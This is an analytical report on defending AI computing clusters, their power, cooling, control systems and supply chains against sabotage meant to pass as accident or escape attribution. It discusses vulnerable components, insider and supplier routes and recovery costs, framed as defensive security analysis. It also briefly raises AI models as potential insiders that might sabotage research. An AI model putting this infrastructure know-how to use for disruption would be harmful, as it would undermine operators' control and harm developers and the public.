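# Protecting AI computing clusters and their power supply against deniable sabotage

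## What an AI cluster depends on, and what makes sabotage deniable

Companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, on clusters of many thousands of AI chips at one site or campus, networked so that they can work on one training job. The largest clusters use as much electricity as a big city, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, so a cluster can run only while it has both power and cooling. Much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors or outside the site's fence, and some of it belongs to electricity and water companies over which the AI developer has little say.

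Deniable sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption designed to pass for an accident or to let the attacker plausibly deny responsibility. Concern about sabotage has grown as AI data centers have become larger. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, treats "continuity of compute", or keeping AI data centers running through attacks and failures, as a national security priority. It ranks power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks as the most acute threats.

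### From the power station to the chip

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the electricity's route as a cascade in which the voltage falls and the current rises at each step, until the chip receives less than one volt. High voltage suits long distances because power is voltage times current, and a wire wastes energy in proportion to the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss in the same wire to a quarter. High current is now a problem inside the building too. A one-megawatt rack (a cabinet of servers) would draw about 20,000 amperes on the 48-volt supply that the industry has long used. It would draw 1,250 amperes at 800 volts, the level to which designers are moving.

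An AI cluster's power supply starts at a power station, which shares the transmission network with many others. If one station fails, the rest normally cover the gap, and the cluster stops only if the whole region runs short or the failed station was the site's own. High-voltage lines carry the power towards the site. If a line is lost, the site is cut off from the grid unless a second line can take the load.

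At the substation, switchgear connects the lines to large power transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the site can distribute. If a transformer fails and no spare can carry its load, the data halls it supplies lose grid power even though the grid is still working, and a replacement can take a year or more. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) calls the next component the power distributor. It is the central unit that feeds everything else in the data center, so a fault there can cut off chips and cooling together.

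Batteries, known as an uninterruptible power supply, keep the servers running at the start of an outage. Without them, even a brief interruption would switch the servers off. Pilz and Heim explain that diesel generators take over if the outage lasts longer than a couple of minutes. If the generators fail to start, the servers stop when the batteries run down.

The power then goes to the racks. A fault in one rack's supply stops only that rack, but it can disrupt training far beyond it because thousands of chips work in lockstep, each doing the same computation on different data. When some drop out, the others have to wait, or the operators restart the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. A network failure between racks also halts the job, even though every chip still has power.

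A cluster also depends on a second chain of equipment, which removes heat. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories of how states compete over AI, puts the threshold for liquid cooling at about 100 kilowatts per rack. Pumps push the liquid past the chips, and if the pumps stop, the chips must shut down quickly or overheat. The warm liquid then gives up its heat through chillers, which pass it to the outside air, or through cooling towers, which evaporate water. If these fail, the whole loop warms up and operators have to reduce or stop computing. The American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can also destroy hardware.

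The towers also need a water supply, and a site that relies on them must cut its load when the water runs out. Clancy and Naugle use an average figure of 0.61 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for specialised AI data centers. At that rate, a site with a 750-megawatt computing load would use roughly 460,000 litres an hour, or 11 million litres a day, though actual consumption varies widely with cooling design.

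Pilz and Heim estimate that cooling takes 10 to 30% of the total electricity. Clancy and Naugle estimate that AI sites draw 1.14 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, which leaves about 12% for cooling and all other overhead. The pumps and chillers draw on the same supply as the chips, so a fault upstream threatens both. Industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, switches and fire suppression, run alongside all these stages, and a failure in them can stop equipment that isn't itself faulty.

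An outsider can therefore stop AI chips without going near them. Dave Wulf says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that an attack on a water system, the grid or a substation could take down the AI data center that depends on it.

### Why training gathers in a few places

Chips are concentrated mostly because they work in lockstep. Those that share a training job exchange results continually, so large models need thousands of them on very fast links, which are easiest to build within one building or campus. Slow grid work adds to the concentration. Song and colleagues put data center construction at 18 to 36 months and the corresponding grid work at 5 to 10 years, so a company that has secured a large grid connection has a strong reason to fill it.

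The sites have grown so fast that figures go out of date within months. Clancy and Naugle took theirs from a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The later column below comes from the 6 November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Clancy and Naugle (early 2026) | Epoch AI (November 2026) |
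|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | 751 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 279 MW | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 295 MW | 824 MW |

Epoch AI expects the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, and Pilz and Heim gave 20 megawatts as typical for a new data center in 2023. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

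Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, New Carlisle could have anywhere between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also describe capacity, and a site may draw less power or divide its chips among several jobs and customers.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But each of these companies has many sites, so the share is a better guide to who must pay for protection than to how many sites need it.

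Training can also be split across several sites. Clancy and Naugle cite estimates that a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a network of sites totaling 2 to 45 gigawatts could support 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰. Splitting the work gives an attacker more sites to reach, though a job that spans several sites may still halt temporarily if one drops out.

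### A transformer fire under five headings

In a hypothetical case, a transformer burns one night at the substation that feeds a large training site. Half the data halls lose power and a training run stops. Firefighters put out the fire by morning, and nobody is hurt. Whether the event counts as sabotage depends on facts that the wreckage may not reveal.

A transformer fire is an accident if its internal insulation had worn out and nobody meant any harm. Transformers sometimes burn from ordinary causes, so an investigator has to start from the base rate, which is how often such fires happen.

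If thieves had broken in for the metal, or if someone lit the fire to extort money from the operator, it was an ordinary crime, here meaning one committed for private gain. Extortionists have already targeted the AI industry's suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* reports that hackers stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Mercor paid the ransom, according to a person familiar with the matter. An extortionist has to contact the victim to collect the money, which a saboteur who only wants to halt operations has no need to do.

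The fire was caused by an open military strike if a drone hit the transformer and either a government acknowledged sending it or nobody could seriously doubt whose it was. Clancy and Naugle recount one such strike, Iran's drone attack on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

The fire is hardly a case of model weight theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. As RAND, a US research institute, explains, whoever takes them gets direct use of everything the developer invested in data, algorithms and computing. A saboteur gains only the victim's delay. Theft also leaves the cluster running, so the fire would count as theft only if intruders used the confusion to copy the weights.

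The threats therefore need different defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the security of weights, covert sabotage by states and overt sabotage by states as separate problems, and gives a data center in a bunker as an example of a defence against the overt kind. A bunker would do little to stop a dishonest employee. The threats are linked in one way, though. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that leaked algorithmic secrets leave a company open to better-informed sabotage.

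The fire counts as deniable sabotage if somebody lit it to stop the work and either made it look as if worn insulation had caused it or made sure it couldn't be traced to whoever gave the order.

### Hidden acts and hidden authors

In the first version, nobody knows the fire was deliberate. The operator files an insurance claim, orders a new transformer and carries on as before. The saboteur escapes retaliation and may keep the access that made the fire possible.

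In the other version, the fire is clearly deliberate, perhaps because investigators found signs of a break-in. Most people suspect the same government, but nobody can prove it was responsible. The operator will tighten security, and the suspected government may face diplomatic consequences. But it can still deny responsibility, and its accuser has to decide how much to risk by acting on a suspicion.

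Sabotage that passes for an accident can delay a rival's project, but a state that wants to frighten the rival away from the project has to let the rival guess who is behind the damage. Sabotage disguised as an accident is therefore of little use under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter one another from seizing a dominant AI lead by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue one.

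Hiding the act is also more fragile, because a single finding by an investigator can reveal that an apparent accident was an attack. The disguise gets harder to keep up as the damage grows. Three transformer fires in a month at the same company's sites would bring in investigators, even if each one looked unremarkable on its own. A government that expects sabotage may also mistake a real accident for an attack, and the state it suspects has no easy way to prove its innocence.

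Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* claims that intrusions into power and cooling controls, and disruption of the supply chain, leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. That is surely true compared with a missile strike, but less obvious compared with arson, since network intruders can leave records too. The article describes a study by Clancy and Naugle, who list such methods but don't compare the evidence each leaves.

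### Access, destructive capability and verification

The severity of the threat depends on three conditions. The first is access, the ability to reach a site, its equipment, its control systems or its suppliers. Because a cluster depends on so much infrastructure outside its site, access to a substation or a water utility may be enough, even without access to the data halls.

Destructive capability is how much of a cluster's work an attacker can stop, and for how long. Idling a tenth of a cluster for ten days loses as much computing time as idling all of it for one. Short stoppages probably matter less for training than for most other uses. Song and colleagues report that an hour's electricity is worth less than a tenth as much for interruptible work, such as pre-training (the long first phase of training), as for on-demand services with contractual guarantees. An attacker who halts a training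 run for an afternoon therefore achieves little. A serious delay requires either the loss of something slow to replace or repeated attacks, and repetition makes sabotage harder to deny.

Verification means checking a claim or belief about a cluster against evidence. Before an attack, attackers need to know whether the site runs the job they care about, which they cannot learn from its power capacity. Afterwards, they need to know whether the job stopped. The victim needs to know whether the event was deliberate. If it was, the next step is attribution, which means establishing who carried it out and who ordered it.

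Few attackers combine good access, accurate knowledge and the means to do great damage. A technician may have excellent access and know exactly what a hall is running, but be able to stop only a small part of it. A foreign state may be able to do great damage while being badly mistaken about what it would be damaging.

### Who might do it, and what they would want

A rival state has the clearest strategic motive. It might want to slow a competitor's progress in AI, or to disable systems that the competitor's armed forces and industry rely on. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names China and Russia as adversaries that may try to steal from AI data centers or sabotage the systems in them. An article in Small Wars Journal points to the Chinese military's doctrine of "systems destruction warfare", which aims to disable an enemy's decision-making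 networks before and during a conflict, and argues that these networks include AI systems. This establishes a motive in wartime, but it is much weaker evidence that China would damage a commercial training site in peacetime, when the consequences of discovery could outweigh the benefits of the delay.

States can also act through proxies or under an invented name. The American Security Project describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guard, operating as "CyberAv3ngers", broke into the controllers of a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023 and forced the system into manual operation. A genuine proxy may act for money, the state's favour or a shared cause, and using one distances the state from the act. Clancy and Naugle describe a looser arrangement, in which a state uses information operations to amplify local anger at data centers and at the power and water projects that serve them. Someone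 may then set a fire without any order from the state.

Some of that anger has already turned violent without any known foreign help. CAIS reports that someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilmember who had voted for a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against outdoor equipment such as generators. The Soufan Center (2025) links sabotage threats against US data centers to fears about automation and job losses. It also notes that demonstrators in Nepal burned a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access nationwide, though that site had nothing to do with AI. Such extremists want to stop construction or get public attention. They are likely to publicize their cause while hiding their names, so an attack that looked like an accident would defeat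 much of their purpose.

Insiders are employees, contractors and others with authorised access, who may act from a grievance, for money, out of conviction or on behalf of a state. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as those by outsiders. A breach can be as minor as a copied file, however, so the ratio does not measure how frequent sabotage is. The same report judges that Americans are more likely than foreign states to physically attack a data center in the United States, but acknowledges that intrusions rarely reach the authorities or the public because no rule obliges operators to report them. *Security* argues that AI models should also count as insiders, because a model running inside a data center already has some of the access that an employee has.

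## Routes of access: staff, suppliers, control systems and the perimeter

Employees and contractors already have access to a cluster. An outside attacker has to recruit one of them, tamper with equipment before it arrives, reach the control systems over a network, or get to the site by ground or air.

US government guidance has little on any of these routes so far. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft on AI data center security, covering the computing environment. NIST leaves the perimeter, the buildings, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related project, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The public evidence comes mostly from think tanks, the trade press and one unusual investigation.

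### The Gladstone study

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a US firm that works on AI and national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on 12 months of research and more than 100 interviews, including with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI lab staff and data center builders. In November 2024 the Harrises inspected a data center that housed AI clusters for a very large cloud company, along with former special forces operators who came to judge how they would attack it.

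One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of an AI data center. When asked how long recovery would take, the data center's security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could stop a $2 billion facility for more than six months, and that every widely cited assessment they know of omits this threat.

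Nobody outside the project can check this, because Harris and Harris black out the component, the method and most of the security lead's answer, and randomize the length of the blacked-out passages. They had good reason to, since their sources asked them not to disclose the details. The price of the attack is one person's estimate. It assumes that the attacker already has the necessary parts, and it probably leaves out the cost of choosing the target and getting away unidentified. The repair time also comes from one person, whose job is security rather than buying replacement equipment. Harris and Harris acknowledge that special government authority could considerably shorten the wait for parts. They also report an operator's view that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost variants of the attack.

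The study is therefore decent evidence that one large site had a serious weakness in late 2024 that was cheap to exploit. It doesn't show how common the weakness is, and some operators may have fixed it since. Harris and Harris also want a secure, government-backed project to build superintelligence, and such an alarming finding helps their case, so an independent inspection would be very valuable. But even if the study's estimates were far off, and the attack cost ten times as much and the repair took only two months, the attacker would still cause a long delay at very little cost.

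Money is unlikely to constrain a state that wants to stay unidentified. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable and aim instead to make attacks traceable enough that the victim can credibly threaten retaliation. By that measure, a safeguard that fails to stop an attack can still be worth having if it reveals who was responsible.

### Staff

Electricians, cooling engineers, guards, cleaners and equipment makers' technicians all have legitimate access to a data center, as do construction crews if the site is still expanding. A hostile insider can damage equipment, change settings, let someone in or tell an outsider what each hall is running.

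At a hurriedly built site, an insider's deliberate error is hard to tell from the many innocent ones. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says*, one security professional says that people are the first thing to fail when a company expands quickly, and another says that humans cause most breaches. They blame poor training and talent gaps, and add that skilled workers are hard to find in remote areas.

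*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that states recruit insiders and use deception to get people hired into remote jobs, and that conventional background and identity checks may not catch them. The most detailed public design for stricter vetting is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff at the leading AI labs. The standard aims to protect AI systems from the most capable states.

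The draft standard assigns every job to one of five levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and candidates for the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a manufacturer's engineer making a repair, needs a top-level escort throughout the visit, and the site logs what they do.

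The two-person rule is particularly useful against deniable sabotage because it supplies a witness. An insider has to win over a colleague or act in front of one. The rule fails if the two collude, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs. It also fails if the second person doesn't understand the work, since an escort who knows nothing about switchgear can't tell a repair from sabotage. NIST also notes that safety sometimes requires an immediate response, which leaves no time for a second person's approval. An engineer who sees the cooling fail may have to act alone, but any exception for emergencies weakens the rule.

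Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules to sensitive areas, which they define as those that protected information, such as model weights, can pass through. Pump rooms and generator yards may handle no such information, so the two-person rule might not cover them, even though a saboteur might stop more computing from there than from a data hall. An operator worried about sabotage would have to extend the rule to them.

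Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting inherently limited and leave open whether companies can do it well enough without government help. Officials told Harris and Harris that the government's own process for Top Secret clearance is slow and ignores useful sources, and a specialist in background checks said that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed once the person moves across the country. A background check also covers only the past, and someone can come under pressure or develop a grievance after passing it, so the draft standard adds continuous monitoring. NIST notes that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, which a manager might notice before any technical system does.

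Harris and Harris worry most about pressure from the Chinese state. They say its intelligence service threatens people, including US citizens, through relatives and assets in China. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed former officials, and it mainly concerns researchers who know trade secrets rather than technicians who maintain pumps. Excluding people by origin would be a poor safeguard. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, so the labs would lose much of their talent and still be exposed to anyone acting for money or out of anger.

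The main drawbacks are extra labor and slower work. A two-person rule doubles the staff needed for a job that one technician could do alone, and every visiting engineer needs an escort. Harris and Harris expect strict monitoring to slow research and frustrate researchers. In July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met even SL3, the middle level of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights and the one meant to stop insiders. The scale measures protection against theft, so this finding is only indirect evidence about sabotage.

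Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defenses to help against AI models that themselves try to sabotage research, but leave specific measures to a later version.

### Suppliers

Manufacturers, subcontractors, shippers and installers all handle a component before the operator switches it on. A hostile supplier, or a government with leverage over one, could use that access to spy on the cluster or to shut equipment down later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists cables, cooling and power systems among the things attackers might tamper with before installation. It considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky but warns that products from elsewhere may be susceptible too. This route suits a saboteur who wants to stay hidden, because the tampering may happen years before the failure and thousands of miles away, and the failure may look like any other breakdown.

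A state that dominates the supply of a component can also do harm by delivering it late. Harris and Harris expect China to put its own AI projects ahead of American orders, so that waits for generators and transformers grow while buyers blame high demand. This prediction would be very hard to test, because demand really is high. Such delays may not even count as sabotage, since it is ordinary for a country to serve its own customers first.

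### The evidence on Chinese-made power equipment

Harris and Harris state that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors, and that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. They link to a news story for the second claim and cite no published inspection, so it remains an allegation.

More has been reported about inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that US energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made devices after unexplained communication equipment was found in some of them. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) describes the worry that an undocumented channel could let someone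 bypass the firewalls that utilities rely on. PV Tech's headline treated the discovery as fact, but TechCentral's was *Rogue communication devices allegedly found in Chinese inverters* (2025).

The US Department of Energy later told energy companies that it had found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions after its laboratories inspected about 30 inverters, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Two inverters communicated in ways that didn't match their official documents. The department judged both cases unintentional and non-malicious, and pointed out that such documents often list only the functions that are switched on.

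Reports of undocumented components in imported energy equipment raised a similar alarm in Denmark, which also narrowed in scope. The trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out a link to the American inverter reports and said that the case didn't involve the solar sector. Its statement removes the Danish suspicion of inverters but doesn't explain the components.

Finding no alterations in 30 inverters is good evidence against widespread tampering but weak evidence against rare tampering. If a share *p* of all units has been altered, and an inspection never misses an alteration, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units include at least one altered unit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 units, that chance is 96% if one inverter in ten has been altered, but only 26% if one in a hundred has. The result provides almost no evidence about whether a single consignment was altered for a single customer.

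The Energy Department judged that one altered inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid, and that a coordinated attack across many sites could do more but would be harder to carry out. This is less reassuring for an AI cluster, because one altered component in the right place might be enough to stop a single site even if the grid is unaffected.

The US government has since restricted such equipment anyway. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission blocked new foreign-made inverters from the US market unless they receive special approval, and in August it narrowed the rule to inverters that feed the grid and can communicate remotely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ordinary backup power equipment in data centers probably falls outside the rule, and inverters already in use may stay. An executive order of 26 August goes further and could cover foreign-produced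 grid equipment that is already installed. The Commission acted on an interagency finding that the inverters pose an unacceptable risk. This judgment about what could happen is a reasonable basis for policy, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found a tampered unit.

### Why inspection cannot prove a component clean

Buyers can check their suppliers and hardware in many ways. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, an operator keeps a list of its suppliers ranked by importance, passes its security terms down to their subcontractors and buys from approved manufacturers. The operator also examines critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. NIST treats changes in packaging, specifications or factory location as reasons to look more closely.

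These checks can find tampering but can't rule it out. An inspector has to compare the component with a description of what it should be, and that description may be wrong or incomplete, as it was for the two inverters. Electrical tests reveal only what a component does under the test conditions. If a hidden function stays inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers every second would need nearly 600 years to try all of the roughly 1.8×10¹⁹ possibilities.

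Taking a component apart reveals more than inspecting it intact, but a thorough examination can destroy it, so the buyer has to install a unit that nobody has examined as closely. When chips arrive by the thousand, examining a sample gives the buyer some chance of finding tampering, but a large power transformer is often custom-built, so there may be no batch to sample from. A clean result can also go out of date, because every firmware update or replacement part changes what the inspector approved.

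Harris and Harris argue that screening is inadequate against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. They say they learned of sabotage techniques that support this, but they redact the details. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to installation. No operator could do that for a site it wants to open within a couple of years, and Harris and Harris expect moving production to the United States or its allies to take years.

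Operators can only reduce the odds of a bad component and limit the damage it can do. They can buy critical parts from suppliers they have reason to trust and avoid depending on one supplier for any function. Thiergart and colleagues apply the second idea to the encryption devices that link separate facilities, requiring data to pass through two devices from different manufacturers. But each extra supplier needs checking, and NIST cautions that a more varied system is harder to manage and easier to misconfigure.

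Data center operators sometimes have hardly any choice of supplier. Harris and Harris report that one company makes 70% of the world's supply of a type of chip that monitors and manages servers, and they want the government to guarantee purchases of an alternative. IAPS recommends that governments first map which data center components come from China, then move those supply chains to more trusted places.

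### Control systems

Building engineers and maintenance contractors have legitimate access to the controls for power and cooling, often remotely. Equipment makers may have it too, and the US Energy Department notes that inverter manufacturers could keep a connection for warranty or safety purposes. An intruder who takes over such controls could affect many halls at once without entering any of them.

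The security company Claroty found severe flaws in network cards for backup power units and in cooling controllers, according to TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption*. The flaws could have let an attacker cut power to every server that relied on the backup units, or take over a building's cooling without a password. The manufacturers worked with Claroty to fix the flaws before it published them.

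TechRadar's article reports Claroty's discovery of the flaws but describes no actual attack, even though its headline says that hackers are already targeting such equipment. The Iranian break-in at a Pennsylvania water authority is better evidence that states will attack industrial controllers. TechRadar expects that a hijacked cooling controller could trigger automatic shutdowns, which protect the hardware from permanent harm. The operator would lose computing time, which TechRadar says often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour, but should be able to restart after regaining control.

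The servers also have their own control systems. Small management chips on the circuit boards monitor temperature and voltage, and they keep working when the server is off. In an analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that a compromise of this management layer can cascade across a cluster. The network connecting these chips therefore needs as much protection as the one that runs the pumps.

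The main safeguard is to separate the controls from outside networks. The strictest version, an air gap, allows no connection at all. Thiergart and colleagues require one for the network on which a lab develops and runs its most sensitive models, and an operator can air-gap building controls too. A milder option is a link whose hardware can carry data only outward, so engineers elsewhere can see temperatures and alarms but nobody can use the link to send a command.

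Operators connect control systems to outside networks for convenience, so removing those connections makes a site harder to run. Without remote access, the operator needs qualified engineers on site day and night, which is difficult in the isolated places where many clusters are built. Security updates also take longer to arrive, so a known flaw may go unpatched for longer.

An air gap can fail without anyone noticing. Updates still have to come in, perhaps on a contractor's laptop, and a connection that someone opened for a week of maintenance may still be there a year later. A hidden radio inside the equipment would bypass the gap, which is why the inverter allegations deserve attention even though the inspections didn't confirm them. The Energy Department recommends that owners check which communication functions their devices actually have and turn off those they don't need, which costs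 very little.

If separation fails, it helps to have staff who can run the pumps and switches by hand. The Pennsylvania water authority had to switch to manual operation, but staff at a liquid-cooled cluster would have much less time to take over.

### The perimeter

Guards, delivery drivers and utility crews pass through the fence every day, and anyone can approach it from outside. Someone who gets through, or who can do damage from outside, threatens the outdoor equipment first. Kleyman (2026) writes in *The New Front Line* that for years many data center operators treated fences, guards and cameras as important but not always strategic. That is changing. A security contractor told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, and some operators are building their own substations. Shared guidance is still limited. The Security Industry Association (2026) has published general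 principles for data centers and plans to follow them with detailed practices for physical security.

The usual measures target people and vehicles. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), security consultant John Bekisz lists fences, vehicle barriers, cameras, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Some sites add patrol robots and surveillance drones. Thiergart and colleagues also call for two sets of interlocking doors at every entrance to a sensitive area, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person.

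A fence won't keep out a determined intruder for long, so it works only if guards respond to the alarm before the intruder can do damage. Thiergart and colleagues take their response times from US rules for facilities that hold classified material, which allow five or 15 minutes depending on how the material is stored. Those rules are mainly meant to protect secrets. A thief has to find the material and carry it away, while a saboteur only has to reach the equipment, so a response quick enough to stop theft may be too slow to stop sabotage.

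Standoff distance is the empty space between the equipment and the nearest point an attacker can reach, and it protects the equipment without anyone having to react. Under the standard scaling law for blasts, an explosive charge twice as far away must be about eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure. More distance requires more land, and an operator whose site already fills its plot may be unable to buy any. Some equipment has to stand near the boundary in any case.

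Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that distance along the ground does not protect a site from air attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones knocked out three of the Russian internet company Yandex's data centers in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes such attacks as a new front in war.

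These attacks were open acts of war, so they show that drones can disable data centers, but not that an attacker could do so without being identified. In peacetime, a drone still lets its operator stay away from the cameras at the fence. Drone detection by radar, radio receivers or cameras gives a site some warning and leaves a record that may help investigators find the launch point. It doesn't stop the drone, and the law may not allow a private site operator to bring one down.

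Building underground would protect a data center from most threats from the air. The owner of a firm that sells bunkers told Jones that a hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. A shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, excluding energy, cooling and servers, and take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The owner has a commercial interest in underground construction. AI campuses can also be much larger than a city block. Even with a bunker, some infrastructure would remain exposed, because heat still has to escape and power still has to come in.

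Few companies are building underground, and most sites would do better to start with the cheap additions the special forces operator mentioned. Weak points also cost much less to fix in a design than in a finished building. Harris and Harris recommend bringing in people with experience of attacking such facilities while a data center is still being designed, and letting them test small prototypes before anyone builds at full scale.

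## How much work is lost, and how long repair takes

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still do little harm. The harm depends on how much computing capacity the developer loses, how long the repair takes and how soon the interrupted work can resume elsewhere.

### The cost of an outage

Engineers describe reliability by availability, the share of time for which a system works:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

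Longer repairs reduce a site's availability even if it breaks down no more often. A site that runs for an average of 1,000 days before something stops it is available 99.9% of the time if the repair takes one day, 97.1% if it takes 30 days, and 84.7% if it takes 180 days.

The formula works well for ordinary breakdowns, which happen often enough to have a meaningful average, but poorly for sabotage. Nobody has enough cases to estimate the time between attacks, and a saboteur can choose when an attack would do the most damage. A more useful measure for a single attack is the share of the developer's compute that stops, multiplied by the number of days it stays stopped.

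Suppose one site holds 20% of a developer's compute and an attack closes it for 180 days, or about six months, which a data center's security lead told Harris and Harris was the minimum recovery time. The developer would lose 0.20 × 180 = 36 days of its total compute.

| Share of the developer's compute at the site | Days out of service | Loss, in days of total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 36 |
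| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 5% (one of four such sites) | 180 | 9 |

In this example, faster repair helps slightly more than splitting the site into four. Splitting does not reduce the average loss from accidents if each small site is as likely to fail as the large one, because the developer then has four times as many outages, each losing a quarter as much work. It helps more against a saboteur, who has to succeed four times to do the same damage.

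Moving the work elsewhere can matter as much as repairing the site. If the developer rents equivalent chips after 30 days, it loses the equivalent of six days of its total compute and pays rent, even if the site stays closed for 180 days. If the developer's other sites are already busy, shifting work to them doesn't reduce the total loss, but it lets the developer choose which work to give up. For example, it might continue an important training run and drop some experiments.

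This calculation treats all compute as interchangeable, which it isn't. If a training run needs more connected chips than any other site has, the run stops for the full 180 days, even though the developer loses only 36 days of total compute. A rival may release a better model in the meantime. But if the developer's compute doubles while the site is closed, the 36 lost days are equal to only 18 days at its new capacity. The calculation also omits the price of destroyed chips, lost customers and unrecoverable data.

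### Checkpoints, spares and extra sites

Training runs break down so often that developers would need checkpoints even if nobody attacked them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. After each interruption, the developer loses whatever the chips have done since the last checkpoint.

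Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time away from training. A standard approximation puts the best interval between saves at √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures). If a save halts the job for one minute and failures occur every 186 minutes on average, the best interval is about 19 minutes. The developer then spends about 5% of its time saving and another 5% repeating lost work. Saving in the background can reduce the time spent on saves.

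A checkpoint preserves progress only if it survives the attack, and the developer still needs chips to continue the run. If a fire destroys a site and every checkpoint of a run that has lasted 90 days, the developer has to repeat those 90 days once it has chips again. Copying a checkpoint to a distant site takes far less time. Under a common training setup, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 14 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer in about 20 minutes. The more serious drawback is that each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

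Spare parts shorten the repair. At the site with 20% of the developer's compute, cutting the repair from 180 days to 30 saves the equivalent of 30 days of the developer's total compute. If a day of total compute is worth $50 million and the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, having the right spare is worth about $15 million a year. The spare has to fit the equipment it replaces, and the operator has to test it and store it far enough from that equipment that one fire can't destroy both. Sharing a stock of spares costs each company less, but the stock may run out if an attacker hits more than one of them.

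Redundancy, meaning spare equipment or routes that take over when one fails, can prevent an outage. If two power routes each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both will be out only 0.01% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to sabotage, because someone who knows the site can disable both routes. A single fire can also disable both if they pass through the same room. Duplicating pumps and power feeds adds to the cost of a cluster, but duplicating the chips could nearly double it, and few developers could justify leaving the second set idle.

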